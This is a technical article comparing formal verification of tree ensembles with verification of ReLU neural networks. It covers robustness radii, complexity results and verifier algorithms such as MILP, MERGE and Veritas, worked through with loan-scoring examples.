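# Formal verification of tree ensembles compared with neural network verification

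## What formal verification of a learned model means

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a system has a stated property under every condition the property covers. Engineers first applied it to hardware and conventional software. A learned model is a function that a training algorithm has fitted to data, and verifying it means proving that every input from a given region produces an output that meets a given requirement. A verifier is a program that tries to produce such a proof. *Decision trees* (Blockeel, Devos and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that wants its credit model to be monotonic in income, so that a client who earns more, all else being equal, never gets a worse score. The bank could check this on its past clients, but a verifier has to settle it for every client the model's features can describe.

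Verifiers exist for neural networks and for tree ensembles, which sum, average or take a vote over the outputs of many decision trees. The two kinds of model divide their input space differently, which explains much of the difference between their verifiers.

### Boxes and polytopes

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The input eventually reaches a leaf, which stores the output, either a number or a class. Most training algorithms build the tree from the top down. They pick the test that is most informative about the outcome, split the data by it, and repeat this on each part.

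A hypothetical decision tree with five leaves scores loan applicants on yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores above zero.

| Leaf | Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 40 | below 12 | +2 | approve |
| B | below 40 | 12 or more | −3 | refuse |
| C | 40 or more | below 10 | +4 | approve |
| D | 40 to below 60 | 10 or more | −1 | refuse |
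| E | 60 or more | 10 or more | +3 | approve |

Each row describes a box: one interval per feature, containing exactly the inputs that reach that leaf. Within a box the score never changes.

Single trees are easy to read but seldom the most accurate choice, so practitioners combine them. A random forest trains each tree on a random sample of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting trains trees one after another, each compensating for the errors of its predecessors, and adds their outputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) point out in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that this difference matters little for verification. Both trained models are a sum of trees, which the forest divides by the number of trees.

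Suppose the bank adds a second tree with a single split, which contributes −0.5 for incomes below 50 and +0.5 for incomes of 50 or more. The first tree's five leaves and the second tree's two make ten combinations, but only seven can occur, since, for instance, no income is both below 40 and above 50. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) uses the term output configuration for a choice of one leaf per tree that some input reaches. The boxes of those leaves overlap in another box, on which the ensemble's output is a fixed sum. A tree ensemble is therefore constant on each of finitely many boxes. The number of boxes can still be astronomically large, which is why exact verification of ensembles is NP-hard.

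A neural network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is $\max(0, h)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, write a network with one such layer as

$$y = W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

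where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ the constants, and $z$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which neurons have a positive input. Hold $z$ fixed and the rest is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share one $z$ form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces. Deeper networks behave the same way, with one such list for every hidden layer.

A one-neuron loan model with the score $0.1\cdot\max(0,\ \text{income} - 2\cdot\text{debt}) - 2$ shows the contrast. Applicants whose income is at most twice their debt all score −2. For everyone else, the score is $0.1\cdot\text{income} - 0.2\cdot\text{debt} - 2$, which changes with every euro of income or debt. The line between the two pieces is diagonal because it depends on both features.

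A program can check whether a box intersects a box-shaped region of interest by comparing interval endpoints one feature at a time, and the model's output on the box is a single number that the program can read directly. For a polytope, the program must solve a system of linear inequalities, and because the output varies across the polytope, it must also find the highest or lowest value there. With $N$ neurons there are up to $2^N$ patterns of ones and zeros, although not all of them occur. Networks, like ensembles, can therefore have a very large number of pieces, and each piece of a network is harder to check.

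### The query and its possible answers

A verification query is the question of whether any input in region $R$ violates property $P$. As Blockeel and colleagues describe it, the verifier negates the property and searches for an input that satisfies the negation. If it finds one, the property is false and the input is a counterexample, which the developer can inspect or add to the training data. If the search rules out every possible input, the property is proved.

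The verifier can also return a third answer, "unknown", if it runs out of time or memory or relies on an approximation that is too coarse. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining neural network outputs, describes how the second failure happens. The verifier computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true outputs, but the bounds are too loose to fit inside the requirement, so it fails to prove a property that does hold.

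A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, formally define completeness more weakly, requiring only that every true property receive the answer "true". They observe that a program that searches for counterexamples heuristically and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete by this definition. Such a program is also badly unsound, so its "true" is not a proof.

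The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, puts a price on the distinction. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a correct counterexample and nothing for "unknown". A wrong answer costs 150 points, so one error wipes out fifteen successes. That seems about right for a technology whose whole product is certainty. (Even a sound proof usually covers the model as exact mathematics, and rounding errors in the running program can break it.)

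### Properties near one input and properties everywhere

Local robustness, the most studied property, means that the predicted class does not change within a stated distance of a given input. The region $R$ is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the given input $x$. Under the L-infinity norm, the usual choice for trees, all features may change at once, each by at most $\epsilon$. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls this property stability and reserves robustness for predictions that are also correct, because a model that assigns every input to the same class is stable even though its predictions are not useful.

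One can also ask how far the guarantee could reach. The robustness radius is the distance from $x$ to the nearest input that gets a different class,

$$r^* = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

An applicant with an income of 37 and a debt of 5 lands in leaf A of the five-leaf loan tree and gets the loan. Leaves B and D refuse it. Reaching B takes 7 more debt, while reaching D takes 5 more debt and, oddly, 3 more income. L-infinity distance counts only the largest single change, so B is 7 away and D is 5 away. The radius is the smaller of these distances, 5.

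The usual summary for a whole test set is verified accuracy, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated $\epsilon$. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, report 78% at $\epsilon = 0.2$ for a boosted ensemble of 200 trees, trained to be robust, on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The other 22% can include misclassified images, images whose classification would flip under a change within $\epsilon$, and images on which an approximate verifier returned "unknown". Verified accuracy computed with an approximate verifier is therefore a lower bound on the true figure.

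None of this covers inputs outside the test set. A global property, such as the bank's requirement on income, must hold over the whole input domain. Another global property, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani call plausibility of range, requires every output to stay within stated limits. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies sensitivity, meaning whether two inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as race or age, can get substantially different outputs. With no given input to search around, the verifier has to consider the whole domain. Many practical questions fall between the local and the global, such as Blockeel and colleagues' example of whether a stroke model can ever assign a risk above 5% to a person aged 40 to 50 with a body mass index under 20.

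### Testing, attacking and proving

The bank could test the loan tree for monotonicity by taking 200 past applicants, raising each one's income by 5 and checking that no score falls. The check can fail only for an applicant with an income from 35 to just under 40 and a debt from 10 to just under 12. If the sample contains nobody like that, all 200 checks pass. The tree still violates monotonicity, because an applicant with a debt of 11 gets the loan with an income of 39 (a score of +2) but is refused with an income of 41 (a score of −1).

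A larger sample helps only if it includes an applicant from that region. If one applicant in a thousand falls there, a random sample of 200 will include none of them with probability $0.999^{200}$, or about 82%.

A verifier would compare the ten pairs of leaves in the table. Six pairs have overlapping debt intervals, so two applicants with the same debt but different incomes could fall in different leaves of the pair. In five of these six pairs, the applicant with the higher income gets the higher score. The pair A and D fails, and any debt in the overlap gives a counterexample. If the bank then raises the score of leaf D from −1 to +2, the same six comparisons prove the property for every possible applicant.

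Blockeel and colleagues treat testing and verification as complements, which seems right. A test on representative applicants estimates how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use, which a proof of monotonicity does not. Verification determines whether any failing input exists, including inputs that no real applicant would present.

An adversarial attack is a search designed to find inputs on which a model fails. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) used such attacks in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* to show that, on a digit recognition task, both boosted trees and random forests are extremely susceptible to small changes in the input. A successful attack disproves the property being verified, because anyone can check the counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't show that no counterexample exists. When a verifier claims a proof and no attack can find a counterexample,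 outsiders therefore have a hard time telling whether the claim is correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of test problems for neural network verifiers, addresses this difficulty.

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the robustness radius, because any input it finds with a different class lies at the radius or beyond it. A verifier gives a lower bound, because any ball it proves safe lies within the radius. For the applicant with an income of 37 and a debt of 5, an attack that only raises debt would reach a refusal at a distance of 7, while a verifier might prove safety only up to 3. Together they place the radius between 3 and 7, and only an exact method would find that it is 5. A safety claim should use the lower bound. If a developer claimed the model was safe below 7 because attacks had failed there, the claim would be false, since the decision can change at a distance of 5.

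### Who works on this, and the question it raises

Much of the work on verifying tree ensembles comes from a few university groups. At KU Leuven, Laurens Devos, Wannes Meert and Jesse Davis wrote Veritas, a verifier that searches through output configurations for the best or worst one. *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Cascioli and Davis, 2024) deals with models that have more than two classes. Hendrik Blockeel, lead author on the review already cited, belongs to the same department. John Törnblom, of the aerospace company Saab, and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani, of Linköping University, built the verifier VoTE. Stefano Calzavara's group in Venice trains ensembles that are easy to verify by design. Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella in Padua adapted a method from program analysis in their tool Silva, and a group at IIT Bombay around S. Akshay and Ashutosh Gupta works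 on sensitivity. The neural network verification community is larger and better organised, and has held VNN-COMP every year since 2020, with eleven teams in 2026. Even so, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest that tree-based models may be more appropriate than neural networks where verifiability matters, because their simple structure makes them easy to analyse systematically. They add that large ensembles may still be hard to verify because of the number of combinations. More recently, in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues took neural networks that choose actions in planning and robotics problems, trained tree ensembles to imitate them, and verified both. The ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify, at similar quality on those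 benchmarks. This is encouraging for trees, but the evidence covers only one family of tasks and only ensembles trained to imitate neural networks.

The stakes are highest in decisions about people, such as loans, insurance and medical risk. These decisions mostly use tabular data, where each person is a row of features, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that practitioners already favour tree ensembles for such data. Easier verification is a reason to prefer trees here only if they are easier to verify at the sizes people actually use, the provable properties matter to the person being scored, and any accuracy lost is worth giving up. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani wrote in 2019, the field had no established benchmark that compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and verifiability.

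## Why a single tree is easy to verify and an ensemble is hard

A decision tree with a thousand leaves divides its inputs into a thousand boxes, and a program can check each one. A hundred trees with 64 leaves each have only 6,400 leaves in total, but the leaves can combine in so many ways that no computer could list all the resulting boxes. Complexity theory makes this difference precise, and it also limits how far theory alone can support the claim that trees are easier to verify than neural networks.

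### Measuring the distance to every leaf

Chen and colleagues verify a single tree exactly by measuring how far the input lies from each leaf. Their program starts at the root, whose box is the whole input space, and walks down every branch. Each test changes one interval of the box. The branch for "debt below 12", for instance, caps the debt interval at 12 and leaves the other features alone. At a leaf, the program computes a gap for each feature: zero if the input's value already lies in the leaf's interval, and otherwise the distance to the nearer end. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance to the leaf is the largest of its gaps. The robustness radius is the smallest such distance over the leaves of another class,

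$$r^* = \min_{i:\ v_i \neq f(x)}\ \max_t\ \mathrm{gap}_t(x, B^i),$$

where $v_i$ is the class of leaf $i$, $B^i$ is its box and $t$ runs over the features.

A tree with three leaves might approve every loan applicant whose debt is below 12, refuse the others if their income is below 50, and send the rest to a loan officer for review. It would approve an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 8.

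| Leaf | Income gap | Debt gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 0 | (same class) |
| Refuse | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Review | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The radius is 4, the point at which the debt reaches 12 and the application goes to review.

Writing out every box takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Chen and colleagues also give a faster version that carries a running distance down the tree and raises it whenever a branch excludes the input's current value by a larger gap. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes, about the same as reading the tree once. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the method works for every $L_p$ norm, not just L-infinity, because the nearest point of a box is easy to find under any of these norms. Under the L1 norm, which adds the gaps, the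 "refuse" leaf is 9 away and the "review" leaf is still 4 away.

In principle, the same algorithm handles an ensemble, since any ensemble is equivalent to a single large tree with a leaf for each output configuration. The running time would be linear in the size of that tree, but the tree can be too large for this to be practical.

### From trees to a graph of overlapping boxes

An ensemble adds up the values of one leaf from each tree to make its prediction. The verifier has to look for a combination of leaves, called an output configuration, that an input close enough to the original can reach and whose values add up to the wrong class. Picking the worst leaf in each tree separately may not give a valid configuration, because there may be no input that reaches all of them.

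Chen and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. They fix $\epsilon$ and ask whether any input in the norm ball gets a different class. They then narrow down the radius by repeating the question for different values of $\epsilon$, ten times in their experiments. The graph has one vertex for each leaf whose box meets the ball, and an edge between two vertices whenever their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge joins leaves from two different trees.

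A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge. With $K$ trees, a clique has at most $K$ vertices, one from each tree, and the sum of their leaf values is a candidate output for the ensemble. If the original output is positive, the model is robust exactly when no clique of $K$ vertices has a sum that flips the class.

This is obvious for two trees. The five-leaf loan tree and its two-leaf companion from the previous section have seven edges between them, one for each combination that can occur. The claim needs an argument for three or more trees, because an edge shows only that two boxes overlap, while an output configuration requires a single input that lies in all $K$ boxes.

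### Why checking pairs is enough for boxes

Start with a single feature, so that each box is an interval, and suppose that every two intervals overlap. Take the interval that starts last. Every other interval starts no later than it does, and must also extend past its starting point, since otherwise the two would not overlap. The starting point therefore lies in all the intervals. (If no interval has a lower end, any low enough value will do.)

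Boxes with several features overlap only if their intervals overlap on each feature. Applying the argument to each feature therefore gives one shared value for income, one for debt, and so on. A box limits each feature separately, so the input with all these values lies in every box. An L-infinity norm ball is also a box, so by the same argument the shared input can be chosen inside the ball.

Suppose a leaf in one tree covers incomes from 40 to below 60 and debts of 10 or more, a leaf in a second tree covers incomes of 50 or more, and a leaf in a third covers debts below 11. The highest lower bounds are 50 for income and 10 for debt, and an applicant with exactly those values reaches all three leaves.

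Regions with slanted sides lack this property. In the plane of income and debt, suppose one strip covers incomes from 0 to 1, a second covers debts from 0 to 1, and a third covers all points where income plus debt is between 9 and 10. The income and debt strips cross near the origin. The diagonal strip crosses the debt strip near an income of 9 and the income strip near a debt of 9. Every pair overlaps, but no point lies in all three, because two numbers no greater than 1 cannot add up to 9.

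Suppose one neuron in a ReLU network has a positive input when income exceeds 1, another when debt exceeds 1, and a third when the sum of income and debt exceeds 9. Any two of these neurons can match the pattern "off, off, on", but all three cannot. By Helly's theorem, convex sets in $d$ dimensions all share a point if every $d+1$ of them do. Boxes all share a point if every pair does, in any number of dimensions. A tree verifier therefore only needs to compare intervals, while a network verifier has to check each pattern as a whole.

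### Hardness from very small trees

Each clique is quick to check, but there may be too many to check them all. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a positive output is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence is an input that gives a positive output, and the computer checks it by running the ensemble on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, which is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

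The proof encodes a logic problem called 3-SAT as an ensemble. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Kantchelian and colleagues give each variable a feature, with values above 0.5 standing for "true", and build one tree per clause. The tree tests the clause's three variables, and exactly one path through it makes the clause false. With 13 clauses, the leaf on that path has the value −13 and the tree's other leaves have the value +1. An assignment that satisfies every clause therefore scores +13, while one that fails any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. The ensemble can give a positive output exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution, so a fast exact verifier would solve every 3-SAT instance quickly.

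Each of these trees has only three tests and four leaves, so all the difficulty comes from combining them. The proof doesn't use distance, so choosing a different norm doesn't make the general case easy. A smaller norm ball doesn't help either, because every threshold is 0.5 and any ball around the point where all features equal 0.5, however small, contains inputs for every possible assignment.

Proving that a tree ensemble is robust means showing that no counterexample exists. This is the complement of deciding whether one exists, and it is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a form of evidence for robustness that is always short.

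All of this concerns the worst case, and ensembles used in practice, such as a bank's loan model, are not trained on logic problems. Kantchelian and colleagues allow that ensembles from common training algorithms may be easy to handle in practice.

### When there are few features

Chen and colleagues refine the picture by separating the number of trees from the number of features. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, exact verification takes time

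$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}.$$

The term $n^K$ counts the ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The term $(2Kn)^d$ roughly counts the cells in a grid over the input space. The $Kn$ boxes have at most $2Kn$ ends along any one feature, and these ends cut the space into cells on which the ensemble's output is constant. If $d$ stays fixed while the ensemble grows, the bound is polynomial.

For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and four features, $64^{100}$ is about $4 \times 10^{180}$, while $12{,}800^4$ is about $2.7 \times 10^{16}$. The second number is far smaller, but a program that checked a million cells per second would still need about 850 years for one query.

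Counting more carefully reduces the number of cases. A tree with 64 leaves has 63 thresholds, so the 100-tree ensemble has at most 6,300. The grid they form is largest when they are spread evenly over the four features. It then has about $6 \times 10^{12}$ cells, which would take ten weeks to check at the same speed. But four features is very few for a real model, and each extra one multiplies the count. From 44 features on, the geometric term in Chen and colleagues' bound exceeds $64^{100}$ and gives no advantage.

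These figures are upper bounds, and a local query with a small $\epsilon$ may discard most of the leaves before the search begins. Even so, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for a fixed dimension can be far too slow to use in practice.

### How the norm matters for one-split trees

The 3-SAT construction needs trees that test several features, because that is how a clause ties its variables together. A decision stump, a tree with a single split, can't do this. An ensemble of stumps is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and its complexity depends on how the norm shares out the permitted change. Wang and colleagues collect the results for exact verification, including their own:

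| Model | L-infinity | L0 (number of features changed) | L1, L2 and other finite $p > 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Ensemble of stumps | polynomial | nearly linear | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Suppose an applicant's score is 9.5 and three stumps, each on a different feature, can lower it. The first feature must change by 3 to cross its stump's threshold, which lowers the score by 5. The second must change by 4, which also lowers the score by 5, and the third must change by 6, which lowers it by 9.

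Under L-infinity with $\epsilon = 6$, each feature can change by up to 6 independently of the others. All three thresholds are within reach, and the verifier adds up the worst drop for each feature. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this independence to compute the exact robustness of boosted stumps. Under L0 with one permitted change, the verifier sorts the drops and takes the largest, which leaves a score of 0.5.

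Under L1, the changes to all features can total at most 7. Taking the largest drop in score uses 6 and leaves too little to cross another threshold, so the score stays at 0.5. Crossing the two nearer thresholds uses exactly 7 and lowers the score by 10, which flips the decision. With three features one can try every subset, but with 60 there are more than $10^{18}$. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Wang and colleagues prove hardness by turning any knapsack instance into an ensemble of stumps.

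This hardness is fairly mild. Wang and colleagues obtain sound lower bounds in polynomial time by adapting a standard knapsack method that rounds the budget to a grid. The choice of norm also matters for ensembles trained to be easy to verify. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) prove that verifying these ensembles takes polynomial time for the L-infinity norm but is NP-hard for the other norms. Many of the positive results on verifying trees therefore depend on using L-infinity, whose balls are boxes like the regions a tree defines.

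### The same question for neural networks

Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex*, which introduced a solver for such networks. According to Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, that proof needs only one hidden layer but more outputs than inputs. They prove that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

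Froese and his co-authors start their proof from a graph whose edges have positive and negative weights. The problem is to split the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex. For each edge, two neurons compute the absolute difference between the inputs at its ends, and the output layer multiplies these differences by the edge weights and adds them up. If the inputs are zeros and ones, the output is the total weight between the groups. The proof shows that the network has a positive output somewhere only if some split has a positive total. The hardness holds for any input region that contains even a tiny ball, so a small $\epsilon$ doesn't avoid it, just as it doesn't for the 3-SAT trees.

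They left open whether few input features would make networks easy to verify. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) settle this in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. A network with $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer can be verified in time $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ times a polynomial in the query size. The algorithm works layer by layer. The neurons of the first hidden layer make $n$ flat cuts through the input space, which produce at most on the order of $n^d$ pieces. Within each piece, the network up to that point is linear, so the next layer also makes flat cuts and can split the piece into up to about $n^d$ smaller ones. For each final piece, the algorithm solves a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints.

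With four features and one hidden layer of 6,400 neurons, the same as the total number of leaves in the hundred trees, $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$. Splitting those neurons into two layers of 3,200 increases it to about $10^{28}$.

Froese and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT requires exponential time. For any fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow in proportion to $d$. The proof encodes a graph problem as a network. The graph's vertices have $k$ colours, and the problem is to find a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour, whose value selects a vertex. The output gains one point for each input that selects a vertex properly and one for each pair of selected vertices joined by an edge. With three colours, the output reaches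 6 if the clique exists and never exceeds 5 if it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues do not prove a matching lower bound for tree ensembles, but the construction carries over easily. For each colour, one feature selects a vertex of that colour according to the interval its value falls in. The ensemble has a tree for every two vertices of different colours with no edge between them. Each tree needs at most four tests and outputs −1 if the input selects both vertices and 0 otherwise. Adding a constant of 0.5 makes the total positive exactly when the selected vertices form a clique. Under the same conjecture, the exponent for ensembles must therefore also grow in proportion to the number of features.

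### What is proved and what has to be measured

Ensembles have one general advantage over networks that has been proved. For any fixed number of features, an ensemble can be verified in polynomial time, however many trees it has and however deep they are. Networks can't be, unless P = NP, because Froese and colleagues show that verification is NP-hard even with a single input feature if the number of layers is unlimited. The difference arises because each new tree only adds its thresholds to the existing ones, whereas each new layer can multiply the number of linear pieces. On one feature, a hundred trees with 64 leaves each produce at most 6,301 intervals. A layer of two neurons can fold a line back on itself, doubling the number of pieces, so thirty such layers, with only 60 neurons, can produce about a billion.

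This theorem matters little for an ordinary credit model, which has dozens of features and would compete with a neural network of only a few layers. Both verification problems are NP-complete in that setting, and we can't tell from worst-case theory which is easier. The claim that a boosted ensemble is easier to verify than a network of similar accuracy is empirical.

Worst-case bounds are also a poor guide to measured times. Chen and colleagues timed Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method, which uses a general-purpose optimiser. It averaged about six minutes per image on a 200-tree model of handwritten digits with 784 features, and 68 minutes per example on a 300-tree model of particle-physics data with only 28 features. The time a query takes evidently depends on how the trained trees overlap near the input, which can't be determined from the number of trees or features. Comparing two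 boxes provably takes less computation than solving a linear program, but this makes verification faster only if the verifier can avoid visiting most of the boxes.

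## How Veritas and other tree verifiers search

To prove something about a tree ensemble, a verifier has to find or bound the ensemble's highest or lowest output over a region. Listing every output configuration takes far too long, so tree verifiers rule out many at once, and they differ mainly in how they do this. Three small trees that score loan applicants on age and yearly income, in thousands of euros, can show the differences.

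| Tree | Leaf | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income below 30 | −2 |
| 1 | income 30 or more | +1 |
| 2 | A: age below 40, income below 50 | +3 |
| 2 | B: age below 40, income 50 or more | −1 |
| 2 | C: age 40 or more | −1 |
| 3 | income 60 or more | +2 |
| 3 | income below 60 | −3 |

As before, the bank approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant aged 45 with an income of 35 scores 1 − 1 − 3 = −3, so the bank rejects them. Only seven of the twelve combinations of leaves can occur.

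### An exact answer from a general-purpose solver

Kantchelian and colleagues compute the exact robustness radius by turning the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it finds the smallest change to the applicant's features that leads to the other decision.

The program has one binary variable for each distinct test in the ensemble. Here $p_{30}$, $p_{50}$ and $p_{60}$ equal 1 if the changed income is below 30, 50 and 60 respectively, and $a_{40}$ equals 1 if the changed age is below 40. An income below one threshold is also below any higher one, so the program needs the consistency constraint $p_{30} \le p_{50} \le p_{60}$.

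A second set of variables marks the active leaf in each tree. For tree 2 the constraints are

$$\ell_A + \ell_B + \ell_C = 1, \qquad \ell_A + \ell_B = a_{40}, \qquad \ell_A \le p_{50} \le 1 - \ell_B.$$

The first constraint allows exactly one active leaf. The second describes the age test at the root, which is true exactly when the active leaf is A or B. The third describes the income test below it, which decides between A and B. An applicant who is 40 or older never reaches this test, so the constraint leaves $p_{50}$ free. Only the test variables have to be declared as integers, because the constraints then force every leaf variable to 0 or 1. The solver therefore has fewer variables to branch on.

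Another constraint forces the decision to change: the leaf values, each multiplied by its leaf variable, must add up to at least zero. For the L-infinity norm, the solver then minimises a single variable $b$ that is at least as large as the change in each feature. For the applicant aged 45 with an income of 35, this means

$$5a_{40} \le b, \qquad 25 - 10p_{60} - 15p_{50} + 5p_{30} \le b.$$

Getting below 40 takes a change of 5 years. The second expression is the distance from 35 to the interval containing the income: 5 for an income below 30, 0 from 30 to below 50, 15 from 50 to below 60, and 25 from 60 up.

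MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the easier linear program that remains. In the example, this gives $b = 3$ with $a_{40} = 0.6$, which is impossible for a real applicant, who is either under 40 or not. Dropping a requirement can't raise the minimum, so the radius is at least 3. The solver then tries both whole values of $a_{40}$. With $a_{40} = 0$, the change is at least 15. With $a_{40} = 1$, the solver finds a whole-number solution at $b = 5$. This is an applicant just under 40 with the same income, who scores 1 + 3 − 3 = +1. Since 15 is more than 5, the solver can drop the first branch, and the radius is exactly 5.

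Three linear programs were enough here, but a real ensemble can need far more. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model of 1,000 trees to resist attacks, and the solver was still branching after a day on a six-core machine. Stopping after the first linear program doesn't help much. When Chen and colleagues did this for a model of particle-physics data, it took 50 minutes per example, compared with 68 for the full search, and the resulting bound was only an eighth of the true radius.

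Researchers still use the MILP method because its answers are exact. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the cause is unclear.

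Exact distances can also be used to compare the robustness of different models. Kantchelian and colleagues measured the distances for 100 images of the digits 2 and 6, and the boosted trees and the random forest were the least robust under all four norms they tried, so a model that can be verified exactly may still be fragile. The neural network's distances came only from attacks, which may overstate its robustness, but the linear models' distances were exact and still larger than the trees'.

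### MERGE and why it stalls

Proving that a ball around the applicant is safe doesn't require the exact maximum. An upper bound on the score is enough if it lies below zero. The simplest bound adds the highest reachable leaf value of each tree,

$$\sum_k \max_i v_i^{(k)},$$

where $v_i^{(k)}$ is the value of leaf $i$ in tree $k$. Over all possible applicants, the three loan trees give 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. This is too high because tree 2's +3 needs an income below 50 and tree 3's +2 needs an income of 60 or more.

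Chen and colleagues tighten the bound by merging trees, using an algorithm that later papers call MERGE. It takes a small group of trees, often two, and lists every combination of overlapping leaves. Each combination becomes a new leaf, whose box is the overlap of the original leaves' boxes and whose value is the sum of their values. This works because the overlap of boxes is always a box. The merged ensemble is equivalent to the original but has fewer, larger trees, and the program applies the same simple bound to it. It can repeat the merging level by level until one tree remains, and the bound is then exact.

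Merging trees 1 and 2 of the loan model gives five combinations, the best of which is worth +4. Tree 3 can still add 2, so the bound remains 6. Merging trees 2 and 3 instead would have shown that tree 2's +3 and tree 3's +2 never occur together. The best combination of those two trees is worth +1, and tree 1 adds at most 1, so the bound would have dropped to 2, the true maximum. MERGE groups the trees in the order they come and cannot search for the useful pair.

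Its other weakness is that the number of combinations can grow rapidly with each level. Merging 200 trees in pairs takes at most eight levels, but each level has to list and store all combinations before the next can start. If each tree has ten reachable leaves, a pair can have up to 100 combinations, a group of four up to 10,000 and a group of eight up to 100 million. On ten examples from a dataset of forest types, Devos and colleagues measured an average of 0.43 seconds with two levels and 11 seconds with three, so a user with a five-second limit would have to stop at two levels and leave most of that time unused. With four levels, the program reached its memory limit of 8 GiB after eight and a half minutes without producing a result.

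MERGE was nevertheless a large improvement over earlier methods. Using only a few levels, Chen and colleagues obtained lower bounds between 66% and 100% of the exact radius on nine ordinary boosted models, from about 3 to more than 3,000 times faster than MILP. The method also accepts any box as its region, not just a norm ball. They used this on digit images to find pixels that cannot change the prediction on their own, by letting one pixel vary while holding the rest fixed.

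Treeck, an earlier tool from KU Leuven, uses an SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. It cuts unreachable branches, gives the solver the remaining trees as formulas, and splits the input domain if the solver runs out of time (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020, *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*). Silva uses abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that sends a whole box of inputs through the model at once. According to *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021), it treats the forest as one huge tree by stacking the trees on top of each other. VoTE, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, checks the output configurations one by one and stops at the first that violates the property.

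### Veritas as a search for a maximum

Veritas poses verification as an optimisation problem over two inputs:

$$\max_{x_1, x_2}\ T_2(x_2) - T_1(x_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_1, x_2).$$

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are tree ensembles, possibly the same one, and the constraint $C$ defines which pairs of inputs are allowed. With two inputs, a user can compare people who differ only in a protected feature such as sex. Many questions need only one input. For these, $T_1$ is a model that always outputs zero, and the problem is to find the maximum of $T(x)$ over the allowed inputs. If the maximum over a ball around a refused applicant is below zero, nobody in that ball gets the loan. For an approved applicant, the program searches for the minimum instead.

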